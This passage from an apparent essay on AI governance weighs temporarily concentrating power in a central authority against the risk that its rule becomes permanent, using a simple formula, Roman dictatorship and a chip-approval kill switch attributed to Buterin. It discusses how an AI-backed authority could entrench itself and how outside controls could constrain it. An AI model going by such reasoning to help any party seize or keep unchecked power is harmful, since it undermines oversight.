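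How long that takes makes a great difference. Suppose that a central authority has a 5% chance each year of making its rule permanent. The chance that it does so is 14% over three years and 64% over 20. Let e be this yearly chance, c the risk of catastrophe if power spreads now, and k the lower risk if it spreads after T years of preparation. If permanent rule and catastrophe are equally bad, concentrating power first is better only if

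(1 − e)ᵀ × (1 − k) > 1 − c.

With e at 5%, c at 30% and k at 10%, three years of central control would be worthwhile, but five would not. Faster progress on the defences that Buterin favours would strengthen the case for a short period of control and weaken the case for a long one.

The founders of such an authority could try to make its power expire automatically. Early Roman dictators took office in an emergency for at most six months, and this custom held for a long time, but Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army, became dictator for life. An AI-run army would be more loyal than his. A government with superintelligence also would not need educated workers, unlike the governments of South Korea and Taiwan before those countries became democracies.

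An expiry date is more credible if the authority depends throughout on something that others control. Under Buterin's proposal, chips would stop working without a fresh approval every week, so the international bodies could end the arrangement by withholding approval. This would work only while the authority could not make its own chips or force the bodies to sign. Even a plan to concentrate power temporarily would therefore have to leave some power outside the authority from the start.
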